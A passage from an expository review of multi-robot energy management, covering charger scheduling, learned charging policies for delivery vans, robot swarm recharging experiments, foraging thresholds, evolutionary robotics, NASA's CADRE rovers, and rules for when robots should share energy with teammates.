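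On average, 4.8 of the five robots stayed alive with the planner, and they collected 65.9 items. When each robot went to charge at 30 per cent battery instead, 3.6 stayed alive and they collected 51.6 items. Part of the gain came from a separate fix for robots that blocked each other's way. Without that fix, the planner kept 4 robots alive and they collected 61.9 items.

Naveed, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *meSch*, wanted a guarantee: no robot may run flat, and no two may need the charger at the same time. Their robots are quadrotors, drones with four rotors, and the single charger can be a rover that moves around with them. The scheduler repeats these steps every second or so:

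1. It predicts where the charger will be when a drone could reach it, and sets aside some charge in case the prediction is wrong.
2. Each drone plans a path that continues its task for 2 seconds and then leads to the charger.
3. A central computer sorts the drones by remaining flight time and checks that their visits would be far enough apart. If they wouldn't be, the drone with the least flight time goes to charge.
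4. If the gaps are long enough, the computer checks that each drone has enough charge for its new path. A drone that doesn't have enough keeps to the last path the computer approved, which ends at the charger.

The check in step 3 is a simple inequality. Number the drones from 0, starting with the one that has the least flight time left. Drone $k$ passes if its own remaining flight time $T_k$ satisfies

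$$T_k > T_R+T_E+k\,T_\delta ,$$

where $T_R$ is the time it takes to reach the charger, $T_E$ is the time between checks and $T_\delta$ is the length of a visit, including a buffer for the drone to get clear. A drone that is third in line, for example, must be able to stay in the air while two others charge.

Naveed and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for the whole mission if all drones pass both checks at the start and the software can always compute the paths. The proof relies on every drone always having an approved path to the charger, which it replaces only with another path that has passed the checks.

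The guarantee requires some robots to leave their tasks early. Suppose the robot with 20 units, which needs 6 minutes to finish its 100-point task, has a teammate with 36 units. Both are 12 minutes from the charger. A visit takes 20 minutes, 16 for charging and 4 for getting clear, and the scheduler checks once a minute. The teammate passes the check as long as it has more than $12+1+20=33$ units. After 3 minutes it is down to 33, so the scheduler sends the first robot to charge 3 minutes before it would finish its task, and the team loses 100 points.

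In a better schedule, the robot could have finished its task, reached the charger at minute 18, charged for 14 minutes instead of 16 and got clear at minute 36, just as its teammate arrived with an empty battery. It would have had 30 units, enough to travel back, do another 6-minute task and return. meSch can't find this schedule because it treats the length of a visit as fixed and doesn't account for the value of a task.

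### Testing the schedule

Naveed and colleagues compared several schedulers on four simulated drones. An earlier method that checked each drone's energy but didn't coordinate their returns twice sent all four to the charger at the same time. With only the gap check from meSch, the drones' visits didn't overlap, but they broke the energy limit four times. With the full meSch method, the drones made eight visits without overlapping or breaking the limit. An existing alternative staggers visits by using control barrier functions to enforce a different minimum energy level for each robot, but it works only for a very simple model of robot motion.

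Naveed and colleagues also ran meSch on three real quadrotors with a fixed charger and on two with a rover, and simulated a team of 40. In all these tests, they treated recharging as instantaneous and left a buffer of 15 seconds between visits. At that rate, 40 drones can each visit the charger once in ten minutes. If each visit took 16 minutes, one round would take more than ten hours. The tests therefore show that meSch can keep drones from arriving together, but not that one charger could keep a large team flying.

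A follow-up gives a formula for how large a team one charger can support. In Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions*, the largest safe team at the start of a mission is

$$N^{*}=1+\left\lfloor\frac{T_{\min}-T_R-T_E}{T_\delta}\right\rfloor ,$$

where $T_{\min}$ is the shortest remaining flight time in the team and the brackets mean rounding down. If every robot in the example starts with a full battery of 40 units, $(40-12-1)/20$ is 1.35, so the charger can support two robots. With instantaneous charging, a visit would take only the 4 minutes for getting clear, and the charger could support seven. A similar condition determines whether a new drone may join a mission that is already under way.

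The follow-up also fixes a weakness of meSch, which depends on one central computer. With each decision, the computer now sends every drone its place in the queue. If the next message doesn't arrive in time, the drone at the front flies to the charger and the others hover until it is their turn. The gap check has already ensured that they have enough charge to wait.

The drones in this version search an area where information goes out of date, concentrating on the places where they have the most to learn. The search planner ignores batteries, and the scheduler overrides it when a drone has to charge. The combination worked in experiments with real quadrotors, and the scheduler also handled 30 simulated ones. The comparison with other schedulers counted visits, overlaps and energy violations, but didn't measure how much searching the team lost to early returns.

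### Guessing how busy the charger will be

A team without a reliable radio link can't negotiate a schedule, but each member can try to predict when the charger will be crowded. The economist W. Brian Arthur described a problem of this kind in 1994 in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, where people went to a bar in Santa Fe if they expected few others there and stayed home if they expected a crowd. If everyone expects an empty bar, everyone goes, so a forecast they all share turns out wrong.

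Differing forecasts can correct one another. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes Arthur's example, in which 70 per cent of forecasts predict more than 60 people. Only about 30 then turn up, so forecasts near 30 gain credibility and the high ones lose it.

Grando, Leite and Ursini (2025), in *Agent-based Simulation for Drone Charging in an Internet of Things Environment System*, applied the idea to farm drones that don't communicate with each other about charging. A base station sends them the number of drones that went to charge in recent time steps. A drone below a lower battery limit always goes to charge, and a drone above an upper limit never does. Between the limits, a drone predicts how many others will go, and goes only if that would leave a free place. Drones with charge to spare can therefore top up while the station is quiet. The rule does little for a drone that is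 already low, because it has to go even if it predicts that the station will be full.

The researchers varied nine settings over 5,120 simulated runs. At least one drone ran out of battery in 21.7 per cent of the runs, and on average only 38 per cent of the drones survived in those runs. Whether a run lost any drones depended most on how fast they used energy and on the lower battery limit. The number of forecasting formulas per drone, and how much past data the formulas used, had little effect. Designers would therefore probably prevent more losses by setting a sufficient battery reserve than by improving the forecasts.

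Unlike that study, *Agent-Based Simulation of UAV Battery Recharging for IoT Applications* (Grando, Leite and colleagues, 2025) includes a simpler rule for comparison. The researchers simulated 100 drones with charging places for 30 or 40 per cent of them. When drones used no more than 12 per cent of their battery per time step, none ran flat, whether they predicted crowding or went to charge at 25 per cent. At 15 per cent per step, every drone using the 25 per cent threshold ran flat, while some of those that predicted crowding survived. At that rate, a drone that waits until 25 per cent has less than two steps of charge left, so it has little chance to try again if the station is full.

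These simulations leave out much of what makes sharing a charger difficult. Drones swap their batteries in a single time step, and a drone that finds the station full doesn't join a queue. The results support predicting crowds when charging places are scarce and demand is very high, but they can't show how much waiting time the predictions would save.

### Vans that learn when to charge

Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz gave each van more control over its charging than the drones had. The vans follow fixed delivery routes, and at every stop each one decides whether to charge, at which station and up to what level. A van succeeds if it finishes its route on time without its battery falling below 10 per cent. About half the vans don't start with enough charge to do that.

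The vans send no messages and reserve no places. Each knows its own position, charge and remaining time, and can see what fraction of the connectors at nearby stations are busy, but not how many vehicles are queueing. Its software estimates what share of a stop it would spend charging, as opposed to waiting, with the formula

$$\kappa=\frac{E(1-\rho)}{E(1-\rho)+\rho^{E}},$$

where $E$ is the number of connectors and $\rho$ is the average fraction in use. At 90 per cent occupancy, a van expects to charge for about 6 minutes of a half-hour stop at a station with two connectors, and for about 16 minutes at a station with six. It then works out how much charge it would gain in that time. A small neural network combines this figure with the length of the detour and with how much time and energy the van has left.

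Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz trained the networks with NEAT, which evolves them through mutation and selection, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy in small steps. They used four cities for training: Madrid, Los Angeles, Chongqing and São Paulo. They then tested the networks without further training on those four and 16 others, with one fixed scenario for each city. For comparison, they built a planner that was given every route and every future queue in advance.

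| Controller | What it uses | Shifts completed |
|---|---|---|
| All-knowing planner | Everything, including the future | 99.5% |
| PPO network | Own state and station occupancy | 98.6% |
| NEAT network | Own state and station occupancy | 96.8% |
| Tuned thresholds | Own charge and remaining route | About 80% in contended cities |
| Greedy rule: nearest station at 20%, charge to full | Own charge | 73% |

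The PPO and NEAT figures are for the better version of each, which scores all the nearby stations together. The tuned thresholds did better in less crowded cities, and their average score over all 20 cities corresponds to roughly 92 per cent of shifts.

The average wait per charging session fell from about 45 minutes under the greedy rule to 9.5 under the tuned thresholds, and to under 2 with the learned controllers. Most of the reduction therefore came from the thresholds, even though they ignore queues. A van with tuned thresholds charges only if it couldn't otherwise finish its route, and takes only what it needs plus a margin, which leaves the connectors free for other vans. The learned controllers take occupancy into account, which removed most of the remaining wait.

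### Partial charging and busy stations

The learned controllers were not told to charge partially, but the PPO network learned to stop just past 80 per cent, where charging slows down. In the simulation, a van with a 60 kWh battery on a 50 kW charger takes about 43 minutes to go from 20 to 80 per cent, and another 43 to reach 99. Leaving at 80 per cent saves the van the second 43 minutes and frees the connector for another van. On one route in Cairo that needed more than one stop, the PPO van made several short top-ups and finished on time, while the vans using the greedy rule and the tuned thresholds each made one long stop and ran out of time. The networks trained with NEAT tended to charge towards full.

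The vans also learned to avoid busy stations. To test this, Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz made the most popular station in Jakarta report that it was full when it was free. Its share of the fleet's charging fell from 33 per cent to zero, but the fleet's score dropped only from 1.00 to 0.98 because the neighbouring stations had room. This is good evidence that the vans respond to occupancy, but it also means that false reports from a station, whether accidental or deliberate, could redirect the whole fleet.

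Some learned controllers charged far too often. In Manila, vans controlled by a version of NEAT that scored each station separately stopped to charge 19.6 times each, compared with 1.2 for the best PPO network, and most of the NEAT vans failed. A controller that scores each station separately can't account for another free station nearby.

### What if there aren't enough chargers?

Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz kept only scenarios in which the all-knowing planner could complete almost every shift. There was nearly always some way for everyone to charge, so the vans rarely had to settle whose work mattered more. In a harder test, the researchers used larger vans with bigger batteries and assigned 25 to each station. The tuned thresholds then beat every learned controller in Cairo, Paris, Tokyo and Toronto. Even with the thresholds, more than a quarter of the vans in Toronto failed.

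It is also unclear how far the vans learned to account for each other. NEAT trained on the fleet's reward, which is the average of its members' results. PPO trained one van at a time on that van's own result, while the others ran earlier versions of the policy. PPO therefore rewarded a van for avoiding queues that would delay it, but did not directly reward it for avoiding causing them. This was enough for near-perfect results when each van had its own route and all deliveries counted equally, but it might not be when a robot must give up its place at the charger so a teammate can return to a more valuable joint task.

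These results all come from simulations in which every van ran the same controller. None of the vans had a private reward for survival, and an empty battery counted as a failed shift, much like a late finish. If some vans got extra reward for a full battery, they would have a reason to stay plugged in past 80 per cent while others waited. The study didn't test whether the rest of the fleet could adapt to that.

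## What happened when robot swarms managed their own energy?

A real robot whose battery runs out becomes an obstacle to the others, whereas a simulated vehicle usually just stops contributing. Serge Kernbach, a roboticist at the University of Stuttgart, and colleagues saw how this can affect a team when they ran swarms of up to 50 Jasmines, robots about 3 centimetres long that find a dock and recharge by themselves. The robots' regular task was to drive around an arena and report sensor readings.

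A Jasmine robot's battery lasts about 75 minutes. *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (Kernbach, 2011) describes the robot's maintenance drive as a set of voltage bands.

| Battery voltage | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 4.0 V, while charging | Counts as satisfied at 80–85% charge and can leave, so that another robot can use the slot |
| 3.7 to 4.0 V | Works |
| 3.2 to 3.7 V | Weighs its hunger against the priority of its task |
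| 3.05 to 3.2 V | Drops everything and looks for a dock, with 3 to 5 minutes left at most |
| Below 3.05 V | Stops and waits for a person to recharge it |

In the middle voltage band, a robot's hunger rises as its voltage falls, and the robot acts on whichever is higher, its hunger or its task's priority. If its hunger is 0.7 and its task has a priority of 0.6, it looks for a dock. In the band below, it looks for a dock whatever the task's priority. Kernbach admits that breaking off a joint activity this way is unusual in robotics, but justifies it as good for the team, because a dead robot can disrupt what the others are doing.

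In the middle band, unlike with a fixed threshold, the robot's decision depends on the task's importance. Suppose hunger is the fraction of the battery that is empty. The robot with 15 of its 40 units then has a hunger of about 0.63. It leaves a task of priority 0.6 at once, but stays with a task of priority 0.8 until it is down to 8 units, by which time it has finished the task. Priorities between 0.7 and 0.775 are as bad as battery thresholds between 9 and 12 units, because neither hunger nor those thresholds depend on the distance to the charger.

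### How much of the time could the robots work?

Kernbach measures a swarm's efficiency as the share of time its robots spend working:

$$\Phi=\frac{t_{\text{task}}}{t_{\text{task}}+t_{\text{recharging}}}.$$

A partly discharged Jasmine robot takes about as long to recharge as it took to use up the charge, so $\Phi$ can't exceed 0.5. A robot alone in the arena reached 0.45 to 0.48. A full charge takes about 90 minutes, so a robot that works for 75 minutes per full charge has a $\Phi$ of 0.45. Leaving at 4.0 V avoids the slow last part of the charge, which some of the delivery vans also learned to skip.

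The charging speed limits how much of the time a robot can work. The robot in the running example charges twice as fast as it uses charge, so it could work two thirds of the time if it didn't have to travel. But the trips between task and charger use 24 of its 40 units of charge, so it works for only 16 minutes of each 60-minute cycle, or 27 per cent.

Swarms did much worse than single robots. Robots queued for the charging dock, well-charged ones occupied slots that others needed urgently, and crowds around the dock blocked the way in. Hand-coded strategies reached an efficiency of about 0.18, and strategies based on animal behaviour reached up to 0.33.

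Adding robots made matters worse. *Specialization and generalization of robot behaviour in swarm energy foraging* (2011), a fuller account of the Jasmine experiments, explains that if the arena grows with the swarm, each robot has to search a larger area to find the dock. Each robot's search time rises in proportion to the number of robots, so the energy the whole swarm uses for searching rises with the square of that number, while the work it does rises only linearly. When 50 or 60 robots shared a fixed arena of 1.6 square metres, almost none of them could move.

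### When every robot gets hungry at once

The researchers then compared ways of deciding when to charge. In the simplest, all robots had the same charging threshold. They also started with the same charge, so they all needed to recharge at nearly the same time. The first to arrive filled the charging slots, and the rest gathered in a waiting area. When the slots came free, all the waiting robots set off together and got in each other's way again.

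The alternative used two kinds of robot, modelled on two habits of foraging animals. A "spontaneous" robot went to charge early and took only a small, fixed amount. If it met waiting robots on the way, it treated their need for the dock as more urgent and went back to work. An "inertial" robot usually kept doing what it was already doing. Its tendency to charge built up gradually, and it stayed at work longer when many teammates were waiting and left to charge sooner when many were working.

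The table gives the results for six real robots and three charging slots, which is just enough if half the robots charge while the other half work.

| Swarm of six | Share of time spent working | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for all | About 16% | Above the critical level |
| All inertial | 24.7% | Above the critical level |
| All spontaneous | 47.8% | Below the critical level |
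| Three of each kind | 37.8% | Above the critical level |

The spontaneous swarm came close to the ceiling of 50 per cent, but only by running its batteries down, which it could not have kept up for long. The mixed swarm did more than twice as much work as the swarm with one threshold and kept its charge up. Its robots charged at different times and for different lengths of time, without a schedule or a central computer, so they seldom all needed the dock at once.

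With ten robots and the same three slots, the mixed swarm worked about 30 per cent of the time, and some of its robots ran flat. The swarm with one threshold still worked about 16 per cent of the time, and three or four of its robots ran flat, leaving six or seven, which is roughly what three slots can support. In the largest test, with 30 robots and five slots, the mixed swarm worked 23 per cent of the time and the swarm with one threshold worked 13 per cent, but half the robots in each swarm had run flat by the end.

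The researchers describe these deaths as a kind of self-regulation, since the survivors have more energy and more space. They suggest that a swarm should allow for this, for instance by switching some robots to standby. Standby is much better than letting robots run out of energy, because a robot with a charged battery can replace a teammate later, while one with a flat battery is an obstacle. In an overcrowded swarm, though, keeping an extra robot charged and moving may do the team more harm than good.

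These experiments used real robots, with real collisions and messages, but the charge cycle was partly simulated. A counter ran each battery down in 4.4 minutes so that several cycles would fit into a ten-minute run. In the large arena, a robot counted as docked once it had found a free slot. The work was also easy to share, because one robot's departure didn't degrade the others' sensor readings. The benefit of spreading out charging visits is therefore well supported, but the experiments can't show how much an early departure harms a task that needs several robots at once.

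### A barrier of dead robots

In one trial Kernbach describes, a few robots ran out of power near the dock and formed a line across the arena. The robots behind the line could no longer reach the dock to recharge, so they were bound to run out of power too. No change to their charging rule could have saved them at that point. Kernbach proposed that robots link up into a larger body that could climb over the barrier, and the team built prototypes that could join together.

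The rule for the lowest working band may have contributed to the blockage. It sends every robot with a nearly empty battery towards the dock, including those that won't get there, so robots that run out of power are likely to stop on the route that all the others use.

This adds another loss to the example of the robot that ran low on charge during a joint task. If it finishes the task before recharging, it has 9 units left and is 12 minutes from the charger. Suppose its own later work would have been worth 80 points, and two teammates each have later work worth 60 points that depends on reaching the same charger.

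| What the robot does | Task | Its later work | Teammates' later work | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves for the charger at once | 0 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Finishes, then sets out and blocks the way | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Finishes, then stays where it is | 100 | 0 | 120 | 220 |

Finishing the task is best for the team only if the robot then stops trying to save itself. If a survival rule still sends it towards the charger, the team gets the worst outcome instead.

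Neglected upkeep can harm a team as much as excessive upkeep. *Specialization and generalization of robot behaviour in swarm energy foraging* reports both failures. "Social" robots, which gave way readily to their teammates' needs, achieved good efficiency, but many worked until they ran flat. "Egoistic" robots, which followed their own charging threshold regardless of the others, kept the swarm's charge high but did very little work. Neither kind had a private reward for survival. The difference came entirely from how much each robot's charging rule depended on the others' needs.

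### Foraging for a shared store

A decade before the Jasmine results, Krieger, Billeter and Keller had tried thresholds on a need that the whole team shared, an idea they took from ant colonies. In *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots* (2000), the robots kept a common store of energy in a nest, and each robot went out to look for food when the store fell below that robot's threshold. The thresholds were spread evenly between 75 and 100 per cent of the store's desired level. With five robots, two would be out when the store stood at 90 per cent and four at 80 per cent.

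*The call of duty*, a companion paper on experiments with up to twelve real robots, explains the reason for this spread. Robots with different thresholds join the work gradually, which may regulate the size of the team. With staggered thresholds, the Jasmines would likewise have gone to the dock a few at a time. But when thresholds are fixed, the same robots always go out first, so they wear out sooner.

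Later designs let robots adjust to conditions. *Towards energy optimization* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2007) aimed to maximize a swarm's net energy, meaning the food it brings in minus the energy it spends. Each robot adapted its behaviour using three cues: whether it had found food, how often it had bumped into teammates while searching, and how well the teammates were doing. Frequent collisions, for instance, are some evidence that too many robots are out. *Modeling and optimization of adaptive foraging in swarm robotic systems* (Liu and Winfield) then added a mathematical model for choosing the settings of these rules. *Adaptive foraging for simulated and real robotic swarms* (Castello, Yamamoto and colleagues) returned to the ants' thresholds and made them adaptive.

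In a swarm like this, the team objective is itself an amount of energy, so a robot that rests in the nest when food is scarce leaves the team with more energy than one that goes out and finds nothing. Most teams have some other objective, so someone has to decide how much energy delivering a parcel or searching a room is worth.

### How full should the battery be?

Chen, Harwell and Gini (2019), in *Maximizing Energy Battery Efficiency in Swarm Robotics*, had each robot learn how much to charge. A robot heads home when its charge falls to a lower limit $E^L$. Above that, it has an allowance $C$ for searching and collecting, so it charges to

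$$E^U=E^L+C.$$

After each trip, the robot updates its lower limit and its allowance. Both shrink if it found something without using its whole allowance, and grow if it found nothing or met many other robots. Suppose it starts with a lower limit of 30 per cent and an allowance of 50 points, and returns with an object after using only 20 points. Because 30 points went unused, it reduces the allowance by 6 points and the lower limit by 9. Next time it charges to 65 per cent instead of 80.

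In simulations with 2 to 256 robots, the method made swarms up to two or three times as efficient as a swarm with no energy strategy. The advantage narrowed in crowded swarms, where robots needed their whole battery to find anything. Chen and colleagues also improved two earlier methods by combining them with this one. One was an adapted version of Liu's, and the other, by Thomas Labella and colleagues, raises a robot's chance of leaving the nest after a success and lowers it after a failure.

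Part of the gain follows from how Chen and colleagues define efficiency, which is the number of objects collected divided by the sum of the energy used and the energy left in the batteries at the end. By this measure, any leftover charge is waste. That makes sense when a mission is over, but during one the leftover charge protects the robot if a trip takes more energy than expected. A few easy finds close to the nest would also lower the learned limit, and with it the reserve the robot needs to get home from farther away.

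### Virtual hormones

A hormone builds up when something triggers it and then fades, so its level is a rough record of recent events. In *A hormone arbitration system for energy efficient foraging in robot swarms*, Wilson, Timmis and Tyrrell used numbers that behave this way to set how long robots rest in the nest. Each simulated hormone needs only one number and one line of arithmetic, though it gives less detail than a year-long record of sensor data would.

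The same researchers later combined several hormones in *An Amalgamation of Hormone Inspired Arbitration Systems for Application in Robot Swarms* (2019). One of them, the return hormone, follows the rule

$$H_r(t)=\lambda_r H_r(t-1)+\gamma_r C,$$

where $C$ registers a near-collision, $\gamma_r$ is the amount each one adds and $\lambda_r$, a number below 1, makes the level fade. When the level passes 50, the robot goes home. A single near-collision has little effect, but many in a short time send the robot out of the crowd.

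Another hormone controls speed, and here the team's task enters the calculation directly. The operator sets a target of $I_T$ items by time $t_T$. With $I_c$ items collected by time $t$, the demand is

$$D(t)=\frac{I_T}{t_T}-\frac{I_c+1}{t}.$$

Demand is the required rate of collection minus the rate so far. Suppose the target is 100 items in 500 seconds. If the swarm has collected 39 items after 250 seconds, demand is $0.20-0.16=0.04$ and the robots speed up. If it has collected 59, demand is $-0.04$ and they return to their most energy-efficient speed. Robots receive the current demand value only when they visit the nest. The return hormone slows down robots stuck in a crowd.

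Wilson and colleagues measured a real robot's power use at different speeds and used the results to simulate swarms of 20. The most economical speed was 35 centimetres a second, and the speed hormone could raise it to 50. By their formula, a robot at 50 uses more than twice as much energy per metre as at 35. But the formula leaves out nearly all of the robot's constant power consumption of about 1 watt, which they attributed to its electronics. With that included, the faster robot uses only about 11 per cent more energy per metre, because its electronics run for less time over each metre. A real swarm might therefore use little extra energy by moving faster.

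In simulation, a swarm with the combined hormones could collect a specified number of items efficiently in the time allowed. The speed rule lets robots spend more energy when the team is behind and save it when the team is ahead, a form of arbitration that most of the swarms above lacked. It doesn't account for whether an individual robot has enough energy left to get home, so it would also need an energy limit.

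### Robots evolved to shorten their own lives

Designers can also leave the balance between survival and task to evolution. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, did this with a method called MONEE. Each of 100 simulated robots runs a small neural network, and the list of the network's 54 weights serves as its genome. A life goes as follows:

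1. The robot drives around for about 2,000 time steps and passes its genome to any inactive robot it comes near.
2. It then becomes inactive itself for 200 steps and collects genomes from passing robots.
3. It chooses one of these genomes, changes it slightly at random and begins a new life with it.

If the choice in the last step is random, the genomes that spread best are those that make robots travel widely, because they reach the most inactive robots. MONEE adds the task of collecting pucks scattered around the arena. Each robot passes on its puck count with its genome, and inactive robots favour genomes with high counts. A genome's success therefore depends on both how well it spreads and how well it performs the task.

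Over 64 runs, robots evolved with MONEE collected far more pucks than robots that chose genomes at random, and spread their genomes about as often. But Haasdijk and colleagues point out that collecting pucks and spreading genomes didn't conflict, since driving around a lot helped with both.

Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, created a conflict by making the pucks poisonous. Each puck a robot collected cut its remaining life by a fixed percentage, from 2 to 50 per cent depending on the experiment. At 20 per cent, collecting five pucks in quick succession leaves a robot with about a third of its remaining life. The robots evolved to avoid poisonous pucks when genomes were selected without regard to the puck count, but kept collecting them when the count was considered. In that case, at penalties of up to 20 per cent, they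 collected pucks at almost the same rate per time step of active life as when the pucks were harmless. The rate clearly fell only at 50 per cent. The total number of pucks collected fell as the penalty rose, partly because robots with shorter lives spent more time inactive.

Haasdijk was surprised that the robots evolved to favor the task so clearly over survival, since a robot that dies early has less time to spread its genome. The result is evidence that a survival drive that evolves alongside a task need not dominate it, as long as selection also rewards the task. But death had little consequence in this simulation because the same body returned to work with a new controller after 200 steps, whereas a robot stranded far from its charger may be lost for good. The penalty also shortened a robot's lifetime directly, so the robots had no battery to manage and never had to decide when to recharge.

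In *Understanding Environmental Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm* (2016), Steyven, Hart and Paechter evolved simulated swarms that had to find energy tokens to stay alive, and varied the number of tokens and how much each was worth. Where both were low, the whole population died out within a few generations, before it could evolve any useful behaviour. Dividing the same total energy among more tokens raised the robots' median age. With 100 robots, it was 667 time steps when there were 200 tokens worth 1,150 units each, and 1,059 when there were 1,150 tokens worth 200 units each. This suggests that several small chargers might keep more robots in a real team running than one large one, although the experiment didn't include chargers or queues.

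Steyven and colleagues recommend testing new methods in environments where the energy supply just balances what the robots use. With less energy, the robots may not survive long enough to learn a task, and with more, they have little reason to manage it well.

### Resting together on the Moon

NASA's CADRE mission combines many of these ideas. Its three small rovers and base station are meant to explore part of the Moon's Reiner Gamma region without a person directing each move. As of September 2026, NASA planned to launch the mission late that year for about two weeks of work (Kanjumba, 2026, *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*). It would be the first time NASA has run several rovers beyond Earth as a single autonomous team.

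In *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon*, Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues (2025) describe a hardware timer that wakes all the rovers for 25 minutes at a time and then shuts them down together. While awake, each rover must keep its battery above a minimum charge, for example 20 per cent, and its processor below 65 °C. Around lunar noon, sunlight recharges a rover as soon as it stops driving, but it can drive for only a few minutes before it overheats. When the sun is low, overheating is not a problem, but the rover may have to switch to a low-power mode to recharge.

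One rover leads the team and plans for all of its members. The team chooses whichever rover is furthest from its power and temperature limits, and it switches leaders only after a large change, for the same reason that a robot needs separate thresholds for starting and stopping charging. The leader schedules tasks in order of priority and rejects any that it expects to break a limit. Since the leader's information may be out of date, each rover also checks its own limits and can refuse or break off a task. The system therefore treats survival as a hard constraint that no task's value can override.

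Whether one rover's rest interrupts the others depends on the task. When the rovers explore, each has its own area, so one can stop while the others carry on. In the second experiment, they drive in formation and take radar readings together. The leader schedules a drive only when every participating rover is ready, and tells the others to stop if one has to. It won't continue with two rovers unless operators on Earth have excluded the third.

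Under these rules, the robot with 15 of its 40 units could finish its 6-minute task. It would have 9 units left, just above the 20 per cent floor of 8, and it wouldn't need to save charge for a trip because its solar panels would let it recharge where it stands. With 13 units, it would reach the floor a minute before finishing, so the leader would postpone the task until the robot had recharged, and its partners would have to wait.

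If three rovers were each fit to drive 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would be fit at once only about half the time, and a formation would spend the rest waiting. It therefore helps a formation if its members rest at the same time. Charging at the same time was the main problem for the Jasmines, because they shared a few slots and could work separately. CADRE's rovers never have to queue, because each carries its own solar panels, and part of their work needs all of them.

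So far the evidence comes only from tests on Earth. Rabideau and colleagues drove test rovers outdoors over areas of up to 22 by 13 metres, and the rovers stopped together as intended when one could not keep to its path. The flight rovers stayed parked in a clean room, where they cycled between wake and sleep for more than nine hours and responded correctly to sudden drops in charge and rises in temperature. The researchers didn't measure how much exploring or radar work the team loses by waiting for its weakest rover.

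## When should an agent spend its own energy on a teammate?

When a formation waits for its weakest rover, the others may have charge to spare but no way to pass it on. In nearly all the teams discussed so far, each member had to fetch its own energy, even when a teammate could have supplied it more efficiently. Some designers let robots bring each other charge, share it directly or replace each other's broken parts. If such help is reliable, a robot low on charge can stay at its task, and its upkeep no longer competes with the team objective.

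Helping also has a downside for the team, because a robot isn't working while it helps, and part of the energy it gives away is usually lost in the transfer.

### A test for when help pays

Helping a teammate pays if

$$\Delta V_{\text{receiver}} > L_{\text{giver}}+c .$$

The left side is what the receiver can add to the team's result because of the help. $L_{\text{giver}}$ is the value of what the giver can no longer do, and $c$ is the value lost in the transfer itself, including lost charge and the time both robots spend on it. All three are measured in points of the team objective.

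The robot with 15 units of charge and later work worth 120 points is 3 units short of what it needs to finish its 100-point task and still reach the charger. Without help, its best choice is to leave the task and earn the 120 points. If a teammate gives it 3 units, it can finish the task and still do the later work. That work would start 6 minutes late and be worth about 113 points, for a total of 213, so the gift adds 93 points. A teammate with 10 units of slack that is about to recharge anyway loses only a minute or two at the charger. A teammate with 2 units of slack would strand itself, and the team would lose if that teammate's own later work was worth more than 93 points.

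How much energy the agent gives also matters. With only 2 extra units, the robot still can't finish and get back, so the team gains nothing. A fourth unit adds only a small safety margin.

Biologists have a similar test, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. Hamilton's rule predicts that helping will spread if $rB>C$, where $B$ is the benefit to the receiver, $C$ is the loss to the helper and $r$ is their genetic relatedness. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) gives the example of a lioness that can save her sister's starving cub but would lose the equivalent of a quarter of a cub of her own. With a relatedness of 0.5, the benefit counts as half a cub, so she should feed it.

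For robots, Butler and Egerstedt measure costs and benefits in task progress instead of offspring, and replace relatedness with the importance of the receiver's task divided by the importance of the helper's. Unlike relatedness, this ratio can exceed 1. In their simulation, two robots had to swap places and would normally have blocked each other. When one had a less important task, it backed away from its goal to let the other pass. If costs and benefits are already measured in team points, the points account for importance, so the ratio is 1 and the rule becomes the test above. Difference rewards build the same comparison into a learning robot's reward by crediting the robot with whatever its help adds to the team's result.

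The rule also applies to risk. In *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents may accept more danger to protect more important neighbours. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) uses the rule to choose routes, because a robot on a dangerous path bears the risk alone while its teammates share the benefit.

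### Robots that deliver energy

A team can assign the job of helping to specialists. Zebrowski (2007), in *Tanker Based Robot Recharging*, proposed a "tanker", a robot that collects energy at a charging station and takes it to the workers. A worker that runs low stops and waits, so it doesn't need the sensors or software to find a charger. In hour-long trials in a simulated hospital, one tanker served nine workers.

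The tanker always recharged itself before it helped anyone. This fixed priority for self-maintenance is easy to justify because nine robots depend on the tanker's charge. The tanker also recorded a trail of points leading back to the last charger it had seen. When Zebrowski switched the trail off, the tanker ran out of energy in two of seven trials.

The tanker spent 19 per cent of its time travelling to workers it already knew needed charge when it served them in the order it had found them, but only 2 per cent when it went first to the one it had seen most recently. Under the second approach, a distant worker could wait for ever if others kept running low nearby, although this didn't happen in the trials.

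The hospital trials tested whether a tanker could work, but didn't compare it with workers that recharge themselves. *A Comparative Study of Energy Replenishment Strategies for Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, Talamali and Groß, 2024) made that comparison in simulation. Six workers either returned to a base to charge or waited near their work for mobile chargers. The table gives averages over 50 ten-minute trials, with chargers that held twice as much energy as a worker.

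| Mobile chargers | Units of work done | Share of energy spent on work | Workers that ran flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, workers return to base | 24,943 | 68.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 12,759 | 64.5% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 20,232 | 65.4% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 27,162 | 68.1% | 0.4 |
| 6 | 29,304 | 68.9% | 0.1 |
| 12 | 29,966 | 61.6% | 0 |

With a single charger, the team did about half as much work as with none, and half the workers ran out of power. These workers had no rule for returning to base, so when help didn't arrive in time, they waited until their batteries were empty. Before a team relieves its members of looking after themselves, it has to be sure it can look after them. Miyauchi and colleagues suggest letting each worker decide whether to wait for help or return to base.

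Adding six chargers raised the work done by 17 per cent but doubled the number of robots. Miyauchi and colleagues note that turning an existing worker into a charger never increases the team's output, because transferring energy takes time and both robots use energy while they wait. Chargers are worthwhile if they are cheaper to build than workers, which may need expensive tools, or if they can carry more energy.

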